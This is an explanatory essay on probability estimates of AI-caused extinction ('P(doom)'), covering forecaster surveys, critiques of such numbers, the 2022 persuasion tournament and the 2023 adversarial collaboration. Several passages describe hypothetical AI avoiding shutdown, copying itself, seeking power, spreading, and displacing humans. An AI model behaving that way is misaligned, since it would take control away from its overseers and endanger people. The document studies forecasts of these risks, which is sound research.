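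AI Impacts' 2022 survey shows how much a median can leave out. The median researcher gave the "extremely bad" outcome a 5% chance, but the mean was 14%, and nearly half of the respondents gave it 10% or more. The share who gave it at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Grace also warns against the common misreading of a 5% median as meaning that 5% of researchers expect disaster.

The best summary depends on why the forecasters disagree. If they hold five rival theories, and an outsider thinks each is equally likely to be right, the outsider's probability should be the mean of their forecasts. A one-in-five chance of a 90% risk adds 18 percentage points to that mean, whatever the other four theories imply. If the forecasters are making noisy estimates from the same evidence, the one who said 90% may have made a large error, and the geometric mean of odds gives that error less influence.

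Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" when estimates span several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, but he preferred to stress that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. That fairly describes where most of the possibilities lie, but the less likely possibilities with a high risk might matter most to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

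### Can anyone justify a figure?

Averaging can cancel out errors that differ between forecasters, but it can't supply evidence that no forecaster has. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no existing method produces an estimate good enough for governments to act on. They reissued the essay in October 2026, when P(doom) was widely covered in the news, and added that the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

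Their argument starts from the premise that a government should be able to give reasons to the people it restricts. If it bans the open release of AI models, for example, some companies and users lose a great deal. A forecaster's 10% estimate is a weak reason for the ban unless the forecaster can explain where it came from.

A forecaster could justify a probability inductively, from past cases. Car insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who are the reference class. The reference classes people have proposed for extinction caused by AI include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps much in estimating whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. They accept that no event has a perfect reference class, but they think AI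 extinction is much less like any past event than a new war or currency crisis is.

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating the risk of extinction from deaths that AI has already caused. Analysts can attempt this with terrorism because there have been many attacks of different sizes. AI has caused too few deaths for a good trend line, and any line would probably imply a minuscule chance of extinction. But that line would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about.

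A deductive explanation would derive the risk from a theory, which is partly possible for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how frequency falls with size and extend the pattern to larger impacts than anyone has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers use comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

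That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the written reasons from the 2022 tournament, where participants speculated that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. The forecasters had no quantitative models for the crucial question of what happens after someone builds powerful AI.

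A forecaster's record on other questions is difficult to use as a reason to trust their forecasts of rare events, and Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other does too, except when it is below 1%, and then reports 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster will have the better score.

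Distinguishing a cautious forecaster who never reports a probability below 1% from one who does takes around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. With the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, it takes around a trillion. If ε is the lowest probability that the cautious forecaster will report, the expected difference in logarithmic score is on the order of ε², because the two forecasters disagree about only a small fraction of events and their scores differ little on each. The scores have a variance of about 0.1, so detecting the difference takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or 10⁸ when ε is 0.01. The expected difference in Brier score is about ε³, so detecting it takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ forecasts, or 10¹².

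These numbers depend heavily on the set-up, in which the forecasters answer different questions and few of the events are rare. If both forecasters answered the same questions, and every event had a true probability below 1%, a few thousand questions would be enough to distinguish them using the logarithmic score. Testing people on rare events is therefore possible in principle, but it is harder to find thousands of rare events similar enough to AI extinction for the test to be informative, which is the reference-class problem again.

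Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push forecasts upwards. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so a forecaster with a wide range of estimates has an incentive to choose from the higher end. This part of their case is weaker, because the forecast with the best expected score is the probability that follows from the forecaster's own beliefs. If someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, that probability is the average, about 0.5%, even though it is close to the top of the range in orders of magnitude.

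Other critics question whether a P(doom) can be proved wrong. In September 2026, Scripps News quoted Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, as saying that scientific claims must be falsifiable "to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, said in the same article that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

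Khlaaf's objection is strong against moderate estimates. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction within a decade a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. If it didn't, the evidence would favour the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.11 (99.9% divided by 90%), which should hardly change anyone's mind.

But a single forecast of a 30% chance of rain can't be proved wrong either. Weather forecasters can show their skill because they make such forecasts every day. Claims close to certainty are also easier to refute than Khlaaf's objection might suggest. If people built superintelligence with present methods and survived for a long time, Yudkowsky would have been wrong, though testing his claim this way would be very dangerous.

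Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, answered the demand for details by saying that the AI he worries about could "start from almost nothing" and develop its own weapons. People may well be unable to predict the methods of a system much more capable than they are, but Soares's answer assumes the capabilities that Xing doubts and gives him nothing to measure.

### An unjustified number need not be too high

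In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander (2023) describes one misuse of these doubts, which is to argue from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that existential risk from AI was one distant possibility among many, and that society should go ahead with AI.

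Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but hardly anyone would conclude that the ship was safe. Listing a hundred possible outcomes and giving each 1% wouldn't help, because the number of outcomes depends on how finely one divides them. He also recalls that early in the Covid pandemic, some doctors took the lack of studies on human-to-human transmission as a reason to relax.

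His argument shows that we shouldn't treat ignorance as evidence of safety, but it doesn't support his own estimate of 33%, and he doesn't claim it does. He is less convincing when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Ignorance alone doesn't justify any particular probability, high or low. Someone equally ignorant about extinction, permanent disempowerment without extinction, and a good future can't give each one 50%, because the total would be 150%.

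Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy outright. They want governments to adopt policies that would help across a wide range of risk levels, including a negligible one. But they also say that restricting AI development would be unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on the essay objected that this claim requires the kind of confidence about the risk that they had just said nobody could have.

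They defend holding high and low estimates to different standards. They set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk because, they argue, people who use high estimates to call for limits on freedom should carry the burden of proof. This is a reasonable principle for deciding what a government may do, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk, just as an acquittal for lack of evidence doesn't show that the defendant is innocent.

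The criticism of methods applies to low numbers as much as to high ones. If there is no reference class, no theory and no relevant track record, the superforecasters' 0.38% and Thorstad's one in five million lack support too. A sceptic defending a low figure needs arguments about AI itself, such as reasons to think that advanced systems won't seek power or that people could stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have a rough figure in mind themselves. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her P(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic, they remarked that it was about a thousand times too high for that label, which implies a figure of about 0.015%.

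People also have to act without a justified number. A government makes a decision about the risk whether it restricts AI development or allows it to continue. A PhD student who works on modelling AI risk argued in a discussion on Marcus's newsletter that P(doom) matters only for specific decisions, and that people should start by finding the threshold at which a decision would change.

For example, suppose that a safety rule would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and that it would have to lower the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points to justify its cost. The rule is then worthwhile if the risk is above 1%. Forecasters who say 5%, 20% and 90% would all favour it despite their disagreement, while someone who says 0.1% would oppose it. If the rule cost a hundredth as much, even that person would favour it. This is one way to understand the advice to look for policies that don't depend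 on a precise estimate, although the estimate matters most for the most expensive proposals, such as stopping AI development.

Another commenter on the essay pointed out that a single P(doom) may not be the right probability for any decision. An estimate of asteroid risk normally assumes that nobody deflects the asteroid, so it measures the risk without a policy. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies already try to make their products controllable to sell them. A policymaker needs to compare the risk if a particular law passes with the risk if it doesn't. Someone might give a low P(doom) only because they expect the law to pass, and an opponent of the law could then quote that number as a reason to reject it.

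### Whether to talk about P(doom) at all

Some people who take the danger seriously would like to drop the term "P(doom)". King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, objects first that its ambiguity hides what people are arguing about. When two people give different numbers, readers can't tell from the numbers if they disagree about whether language models can lead to human-level AI, whether such AI would quickly become superintelligent, or how hard it would be to align.

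King also thinks that quoting a probability of AI extinction is poor persuasion. Most people find both explicit probabilities and AI extinction strange, so hearing them together makes people more likely to dismiss the speaker. Campaigners made the public care about nuclear war and climate change without centring their argument on a personal probability. He suggests getting people used to probabilities in harmless settings, such as a 60% chance of going to a party, and describing AI to a general audience simply as a gamble with an unproven technology.

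King's other complaint is that some people use a high P(doom) to show that they belong to the group, which makes their stated estimates less reliable as evidence of what they believe. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* doubted that the term was the main problem, because believing that AI might kill everyone sets a person apart far more than using the term does. King offers no data on how many people exaggerate, and describes the post as speculation informed by arguments on Twitter.

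Harford asks what the forecasts are for. Some predictions are small talk, some attract attention or build a reputation, and some help people make decisions, but even an accurate one may not help with a decision. He retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a mainframe computer company, who carefully forecast world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. They might have got the total exactly right and still missed that much of the computing would happen on laptops and game consoles, which was what mattered to the company. An accurate P(doom) could be unhelpful in a similar way, because nobody could work out from it which safeguards to build.

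Harford sees more promise in forecasting smaller harms. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that involves Tetlock, AI models forecast a range of disasters, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. People will be able to score the forecasts of smaller disasters by checking whether they happen. A forecaster who repeatedly misjudges these would lose some credibility on the larger ones.

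It is uncertain how much credibility success at predicting smaller harms lends to forecasts of extinction. The causes of a billion-pound loss may have little in common with those of extinction, and, as titotal argues about existential risks in general, past data are least reliable in the range that matters most. A forecaster could predict cyberattacks very well and have no idea whether a superintelligent system would keep people alive.

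Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects for much the same reason as Harford, but they warn that making a question easy to score can make it meaningless. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had collectively given a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question's definition of parity was based on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but thought passing those exams wouldn't even show whether AI could replace workers.

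## What happened when high and low forecasters tried to persuade each other?

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an experiment in persuasion as well as a survey. The organisers hoped that specialists would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring good judgement, and debate would draw their estimates together, but they remained apart. The superforecasters finished with a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the AI experts with 3%. In 2023 the same researchers tried again with fewer people, more time and a single topic. The estimates still barely converged, but the second attempt did narrow down what the two sides disagree about.

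### How the tournament worked

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on 169 participants, who worked in teams through four stages of forecasting and discussion until the forecasts closed on 31 October 2022. The 59 questions covered AI, nuclear war, disease, climate and various nearer-term events. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, so it could count even if a few people survived.

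Forecasters couldn't collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and they didn't want to wait until 2100 to be paid. The organisers therefore paid for other things, including arguments that persuaded other participants and accurate predictions of what those participants would say. Rewarding these predictions gives people a reason to understand their opponents, though it can't show who is right about 2100.

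According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert ended with a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups were furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for disease and nuclear war, so some of the disagreement about AI may come from different views of how fragile the world is.

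The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the chance that such a catastrophe would kill everyone, which is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Dividing medians this way isn't strictly valid, but it suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether that catastrophe would kill everyone.

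The two groups also disagreed surprisingly little about the near future, with little or no difference on three questions about how well AI would do on standard tests by 2030. After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that someone would build AGI by 2070, and their median for extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%. That is still a third of the AI experts' median, which did not assume AGI. Doubts about whether AGI will arrive therefore explain only some of the gap.

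Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in their peer-reviewed paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

### Was the discussion any good?

In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, several participants described possible obstacles to persuasion. One said that everything took longer than expected, including about 90 minutes for a single initial forecast about pandemics. Replies to this participant's notes often took more than a week, and by then the details had been forgotten. The same participant said that other people's notes seemed hasty and that the team was "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". A second had never had a mind-changing conversation in a comment thread and kept wanting to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had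 made people stubborn.

The dropout rate was 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, which probably weakened the experts' side of the argument.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 questions, which he thought was too many. He would have preferred to argue about when AI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would pass human level. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, like earlier waves of excitement about AI. He was unprepared to explain why he disagreed, because he had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people thought this. His main success was with someone who believed that AI could not understand causality. He pointed that person to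 the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causality, but suspected that the person had other objections.

Scott Alexander quoted McCluskey at length in *The Extinction Tournament*, a July 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten. The tournament's results were awkward for Alexander, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, so he looked for reasons to dismiss them.

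Alexander first considered the incentives and decided that they were about as good as anyone could make them. He then checked whether the forecasters were any good. For natural pandemics, he reckoned that the base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past) implied about a 20% chance of a severe one by 2100. Experts said 8% and superforecasters 4%. Alexander found both reasonable, given modern medicine, and concluded that the groups disagreed only about things that had never happened before. But even here the experts' estimate was twice the superforecasters', so the groups seem to have had a milder version of the same disagreement where there was plenty of data.

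He took the complaint about depth more seriously. Many participants had probably never encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and he doubted that even a clever person could absorb them in a couple of months while also working on dozens of other questions.

Alexander also asked whether the forecasts were out of date, since the tournament ended just before the release of ChatGPT. On Metaculus, the estimate for an AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15% in about a year. If superforecasters had raised their estimate in proportion, it would have gone from 2.13% to about 5%. Alexander doubted that they would change it much, because most of them already expected AGI by 2100 and weren't worried by it. The organisers had contacted a few participants again in May 2023, and most kept their forecasts. He looks right so far, since the superforecasters on the 2026 panel gave 2.4%.

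Alexander eventually accepted that the disagreement was real. He lowered his own estimate to between 20% and 25%, well above anything the tournament supported, and joked that the part of his brain that generates such numbers would go on strike if he pushed it further. He might have moved more if he hadn't read McCluskey's account. He was tempted to defer to experts in general, but he had already heard and rejected the particular arguments McCluskey reported.

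### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned forecasters

The follow-up project ran through April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

The organisers picked 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected all of them to put the risk above 10%.

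This time the conditions were much better. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator, and began by summarising the other person's view. The sceptics read a series of essays in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could make this century the most important in history. Most of them also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

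Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was unusually strict, covering only human extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. It excluded cases where a large population survived but was permanently disempowered.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
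|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's five-point drop mostly had causes other than the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three cited how governments and the public had reacted to AI in the spring after GPT-4 came out, and one of these three went from 60% to 30%. Another had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. Only one cited a better understanding of something the groups had argued about, which was how often other species died out after humans arrived.

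Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. A sixth apparent rise was the correction of a typing error. The sceptics' median rose slightly and their mean fell.

It is common for opponents who collaborate to change their views only slightly. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their academic rivals reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that it was complicated. Those scholars could often run a study together and see the result, but forecasters can't do that for outcomes in 2100.

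### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues organised their findings around four possible explanations for the disagreement. The first, Alexander's, was that the two sides may never have properly engaged with each other's arguments.

At the end of the project, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group's summary of the sceptical case closely resembled what the sceptics had written. Both included the arguments that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the evidence is mostly theoretical, and that people would probably notice the danger in time to deal with it. The sceptics summarised the concerned group's case about as well, citing the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of alignment, the commercial pressure to be careless, and instrumental convergence, the idea that almost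 any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power.

The sceptics also argued that people should be careful with anything potentially catastrophic, even if it is unlikely. Few of the concerned participants had used this argument. Several sceptics thought their own figures were alarmingly high, and one wrote that for sceptics "a 1% risk is a high risk".

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding isn't the explanation for the disagreement, which seems about right. Some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument accurately without grasping why others find it convincing. But the sceptics had weeks of exposure to the arguments, presented by people the worried side had chosen. Anyone who still thinks superforecasters would change their minds if they heard the case properly needs to explain what hearing it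 properly would involve.

### What a crux is worth

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen soon. If so, some event before 2030 should settle much of the argument. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions.

For a crux to be valuable to a forecaster, the event must have a reasonable chance of happening and the answer must change the forecaster's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned forecaster whose estimate is 25%. The crux is an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, average out to the present one:

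(0.2 × 6.2%) + (0.8 × 29.7%) = 25%

This has to be true of any consistent forecaster. Someone who expected to be less worried on average after hearing the answer should be less worried already. So the crux is valuable because it reduces uncertainty, and the researchers measure uncertainty with a standard formula, in which p is the estimate:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H is zero for someone who is certain either way, and largest at 50%. The value of the crux is the forecaster's present uncertainty minus the uncertainty they expect to have afterwards. With logarithms to base 10, that gives:

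H(25%) − [0.2 × H(6.2%) + 0.8 × H(29.7%)] ≈ 0.244 − 0.231 = 0.013

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe was coming would remove the whole 0.244, so the crux is worth about 5% as much as that knowledge.

The matching sceptic starts at 1% and has a crux that also has a 20% chance of happening. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if it happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't, and the weighted average is again 1%. In percentage points this sceptic moves much less than the concerned forecaster, but the sceptic had little uncertainty to begin with, so the same formula makes the crux worth about 9% as much as an oracle. The researchers chose a measure that rewards proportional changes because they think going from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than going from 15% to 18%.

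The two examples show how useful the median participant in each group found the question on the list that was best for them personally, which was usually a different question for each side. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work. This would have lowered the median concerned participant's forecast to 2% but left the median sceptic's unchanged. Sceptics responded more to demonstrated harm. If AI caused two separate disasters with large and growing death tolls by 2030, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But sceptics thought the chance of this was about one in 400, so the question was almost useless to them as a crux.

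For each group, the most informative question that would be settled before 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Some popular topics were nearly irrelevant. Neither average US economic growth of 4% a year up to 2030 nor a law requiring developers to test AI systems before release would have changed either group's median estimate.

Much faster growth mattered more, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, against 2% for the median sceptic, and every sceptic gave a lower chance than every concerned participant. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would signal greater danger, eight thought it would signal less, and four saw no connection. Some thought it would show that people had learned to control very powerful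 AI, while others thought it would show that such AI had arrived.

### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

The question that stood out as likely to bring the sides together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". When the researchers compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, some version of this question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 pairs.

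They worked through the numbers for a typical pair, to whom they gave the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Estimate now | Chance of a yes | Estimate after a yes | Estimate after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap between them | 22.7 points | – | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

A yes would push them further apart, because both would become more worried but Yael would move much more. A no would bring them closer, because Yael would be somewhat reassured. To get an expected gap, the researchers combined the two forecasts of a yes into one, about 22.2%. Weighting the two gaps by it gives:

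(0.222 × 30.3) + (0.778 × 19.2) ≈ 21.7 points

That reduces the 22.7-point gap by one point. Rosenberg and colleagues instead report an expected gap of 21.48 points, a 5.35% reduction, apparently because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and applied the resulting percentage to the original gap. By either calculation, the best shared crux would be expected to remove about a twentieth of the disagreement.

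It can't narrow the gap much more, because Blake's estimate hardly moves whatever happens and nearly all the narrowing has to come from Yael. Under Yael's own forecast of a yes, the expected change in Yael's estimate must be zero. The expected gap shrinks only because Yael thinks a yes is more likely than the pair's combined forecast implies. Even if a no were certain, they would end up 19.2 points apart, about 85% of the original gap.

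A sceptic with a low estimate also can't expect to be alarmed often. It would be inconsistent for someone who puts the risk at 0.1% to give more than a 10% chance to news that would raise their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

The result would have been very different if the groups had agreed about what near-term events would mean and disagreed only about how likely those events were. The researchers give an imaginary case in which Alice puts extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They differ because Alice gives the growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Waiting until 2030 would eliminate over 99% of their disagreement. Blake and Yael, by contrast, would still be about 20 or 30 points apart after looking at the same report from METR.

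The answers to some questions would even be expected to widen the gap. One question asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their P(doom) had halved. A concerned participant who put the risk at 30% would have lowered it to 15% if the answer was yes and raised it to nearly 34% if it was no. The sceptic in the pair put the risk at one in a billion and would not have changed their forecast either way.

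The researchers didn't ask what would happen if several surprising events occurred together, which might close more of the gap than any single event. There may also be better questions that nobody thought of. Still, these 22 people didn't find a test that would be decisive before 2030, despite having two months and a strong incentive to do so.

### Similar forecasts for the next thousand years

The third explanation, that the two groups had different long-term expectations, had more support. They did agree that "powerful AI" would probably exist by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of the economically relevant kinds of thinking. The sceptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%.

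At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over a much longer period. The set included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10, in each case because of AI. The medians were:

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
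| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each row is a separate median. The bottom row implies a 40% chance of a bad outcome for the median concerned participant and 30% for the median sceptic. The concerned group expected a bad outcome this century if it came at all, while the sceptics spread the risk over the whole millennium.

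80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) mainly argues that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. That is true, but their 30% is not just a P(doom) with a later date, because it includes outcomes that leave billions of people alive and unhappy. The sceptics were more pessimistic than the concerned group about one of these outcomes, giving a 4% chance, against 2%, that people would misuse AI in a way that badly damaged human well-being by 2100. For an AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the concerned group's was 12%, or 600 times as high.

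The sceptics' belief that some people would survive explains part of the gap on extinction, but not most of it. For an AI disaster that kills more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the median forecast was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the high forecasters. That ratio is much smaller than the one for existential catastrophe, but the disagreement is still very large.

The groups' timetables differ most on what happens after powerful AI arrives. The researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom, out of 11, said never.

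The sceptics expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but allowed another 350 years for it to take charge. They gave several reasons for the delay. A long tail of important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. AI would need physical skills to control resources in the real world, and these might lag far behind its mental skills. Useful training data might run short, and governments or companies might decide not to use the AI they had built. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

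The 405-year gap between these dates could partly reflect different readings of the question, although this is unlikely to explain most of it. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that it isn't clear whether AI has displaced humans if people defer to AI advisers who really do represent their interests, or if people gradually enhance themselves until they are more machine than human. Some participants didn't think displacement would necessarily be bad.

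The fourth explanation was that the groups see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a long theoretical argument. Rosenberg and colleagues often found such differences beneath the specific disputes, but they could not measure how much of the gap these differences explain.

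### A search for better questions

The institute also looked for cruxes by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The interviewers asked each person which events would change their estimate of extinction from AI, then which further events would matter if the first ones happened, so the answers branched like a tree. The interviews produced 75 questions, which eight superforecasters then answered.

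The researchers compared the questions from the interviews with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative about extinction. The most informative question overall was whether, by 2050, AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. For the average superforecaster, the answer would be 6.3% as informative as an oracle. Another question was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. Its answer would be 3.6% as informative as an oracle, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions.

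Forecasting sites don't choose their questions for this purpose, so beating them by a factor of nine is less impressive than it sounds. Still, the result shows that much of what forecasters discuss in public has little bearing on their P(doom). The study also found the same split as the adversarial collaboration: superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about whether anyone had solved alignment. Even the best questions removed less than a tenth of the uncertainty.

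### Who took part

With only 11 people in a group, the medians depend heavily on who took part, and the rankings of cruxes are even less stable. Rosenberg and colleagues say they can't reliably distinguish many of the questions from each other, although a few of the top ones kept their ranks when the researchers accounted for chance.

The size of the gap was also partly a result of how the organisers chose participants. They looked for people who had forecast below 1% in the tournament and people they expected to forecast above 10%, and didn't seek out people in between. A few turned out to be less extreme, with first estimates as high as 3% among the sceptics and as low as 4% among the concerned. The 0.12% and 20% therefore don't show how common either view is.

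The way participants were recruited makes it hard to tell what separates the groups. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, its staff recommended many of the concerned participants, and others came through the wider effective-altruist network. Nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters. A difference between the groups could come from their beliefs about AI, their training as forecasters, or their social circles. The conditional-trees study has the same problem. McCaslin and colleagues note that their experts were all highly concerned and their superforecasters all relatively sceptical. The 2022 tournament was more mixed, but 42% of its experts had attended an effective-altruist meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

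The 2023 project also tested the sceptics' views more thoroughly than those of the concerned participants. The sceptics got a reading list and seminars from people who took the risk seriously, and put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned participants, who had no equivalent course in scepticism. The sceptics' lack of movement is therefore quite strong evidence that the usual case for concern, well presented, doesn't persuade people like them. The project is weaker evidence that the concerned group would have resisted an equally thorough case for scepticism.

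## Why do past patterns and multi-step arguments lead to different numbers?

When people forecast from past cases, as both groups in the 2023 collaboration did, their answer depends heavily on which cases they choose. The main alternative is to list the steps by which AI could cause a catastrophe and estimate the probability of each, which makes the answer depend on how many steps there are and how they are connected. Either method can give a number that is too high or too low by a factor of ten or more.

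### Forecasting from past cases

A forecaster who uses a reference class starts from its base rate and then adjusts for whatever is unusual about the new case. If 30 of a city's last 100 large building projects finished on time, 30% is a sensible starting estimate for the next one, and an excellent contractor might justify raising it to 40%. Forecasters call this approach the outside view, and they call reasoning from the details of the case the inside view.

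No technology has ever killed a tenth of humanity within five years, so a simple count would put the risk from AI at exactly zero. That can't be right, since it would also have been the answer for every other disaster before it first happened. A common correction is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n cases, and all underlying frequencies seemed equally likely beforehand, its probability in the next case is:

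(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose the reference class is the 20 most important technologies in history, none of which caused a catastrophe. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a risk of 1/22, or about 4.5%. If the class is instead 2,000 notable inventions, also with no catastrophes, the rule gives 1/2,002, or about 0.05%. The first estimate is about 90 times the second. The historical record doesn't show which class is the right one, so a forecaster has to judge whether AI is more like the steam engine or a typical patent.

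The good record of past technologies is some evidence for a lower risk from AI. Products that harm their buyers tend to lose money, and governments usually regulate a technology after it has killed people. But none of those technologies made plans. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A misaligned AI might try to, and might be better at it than the people trying to contain it. The record is also biased as evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to count a case in which it had happened.

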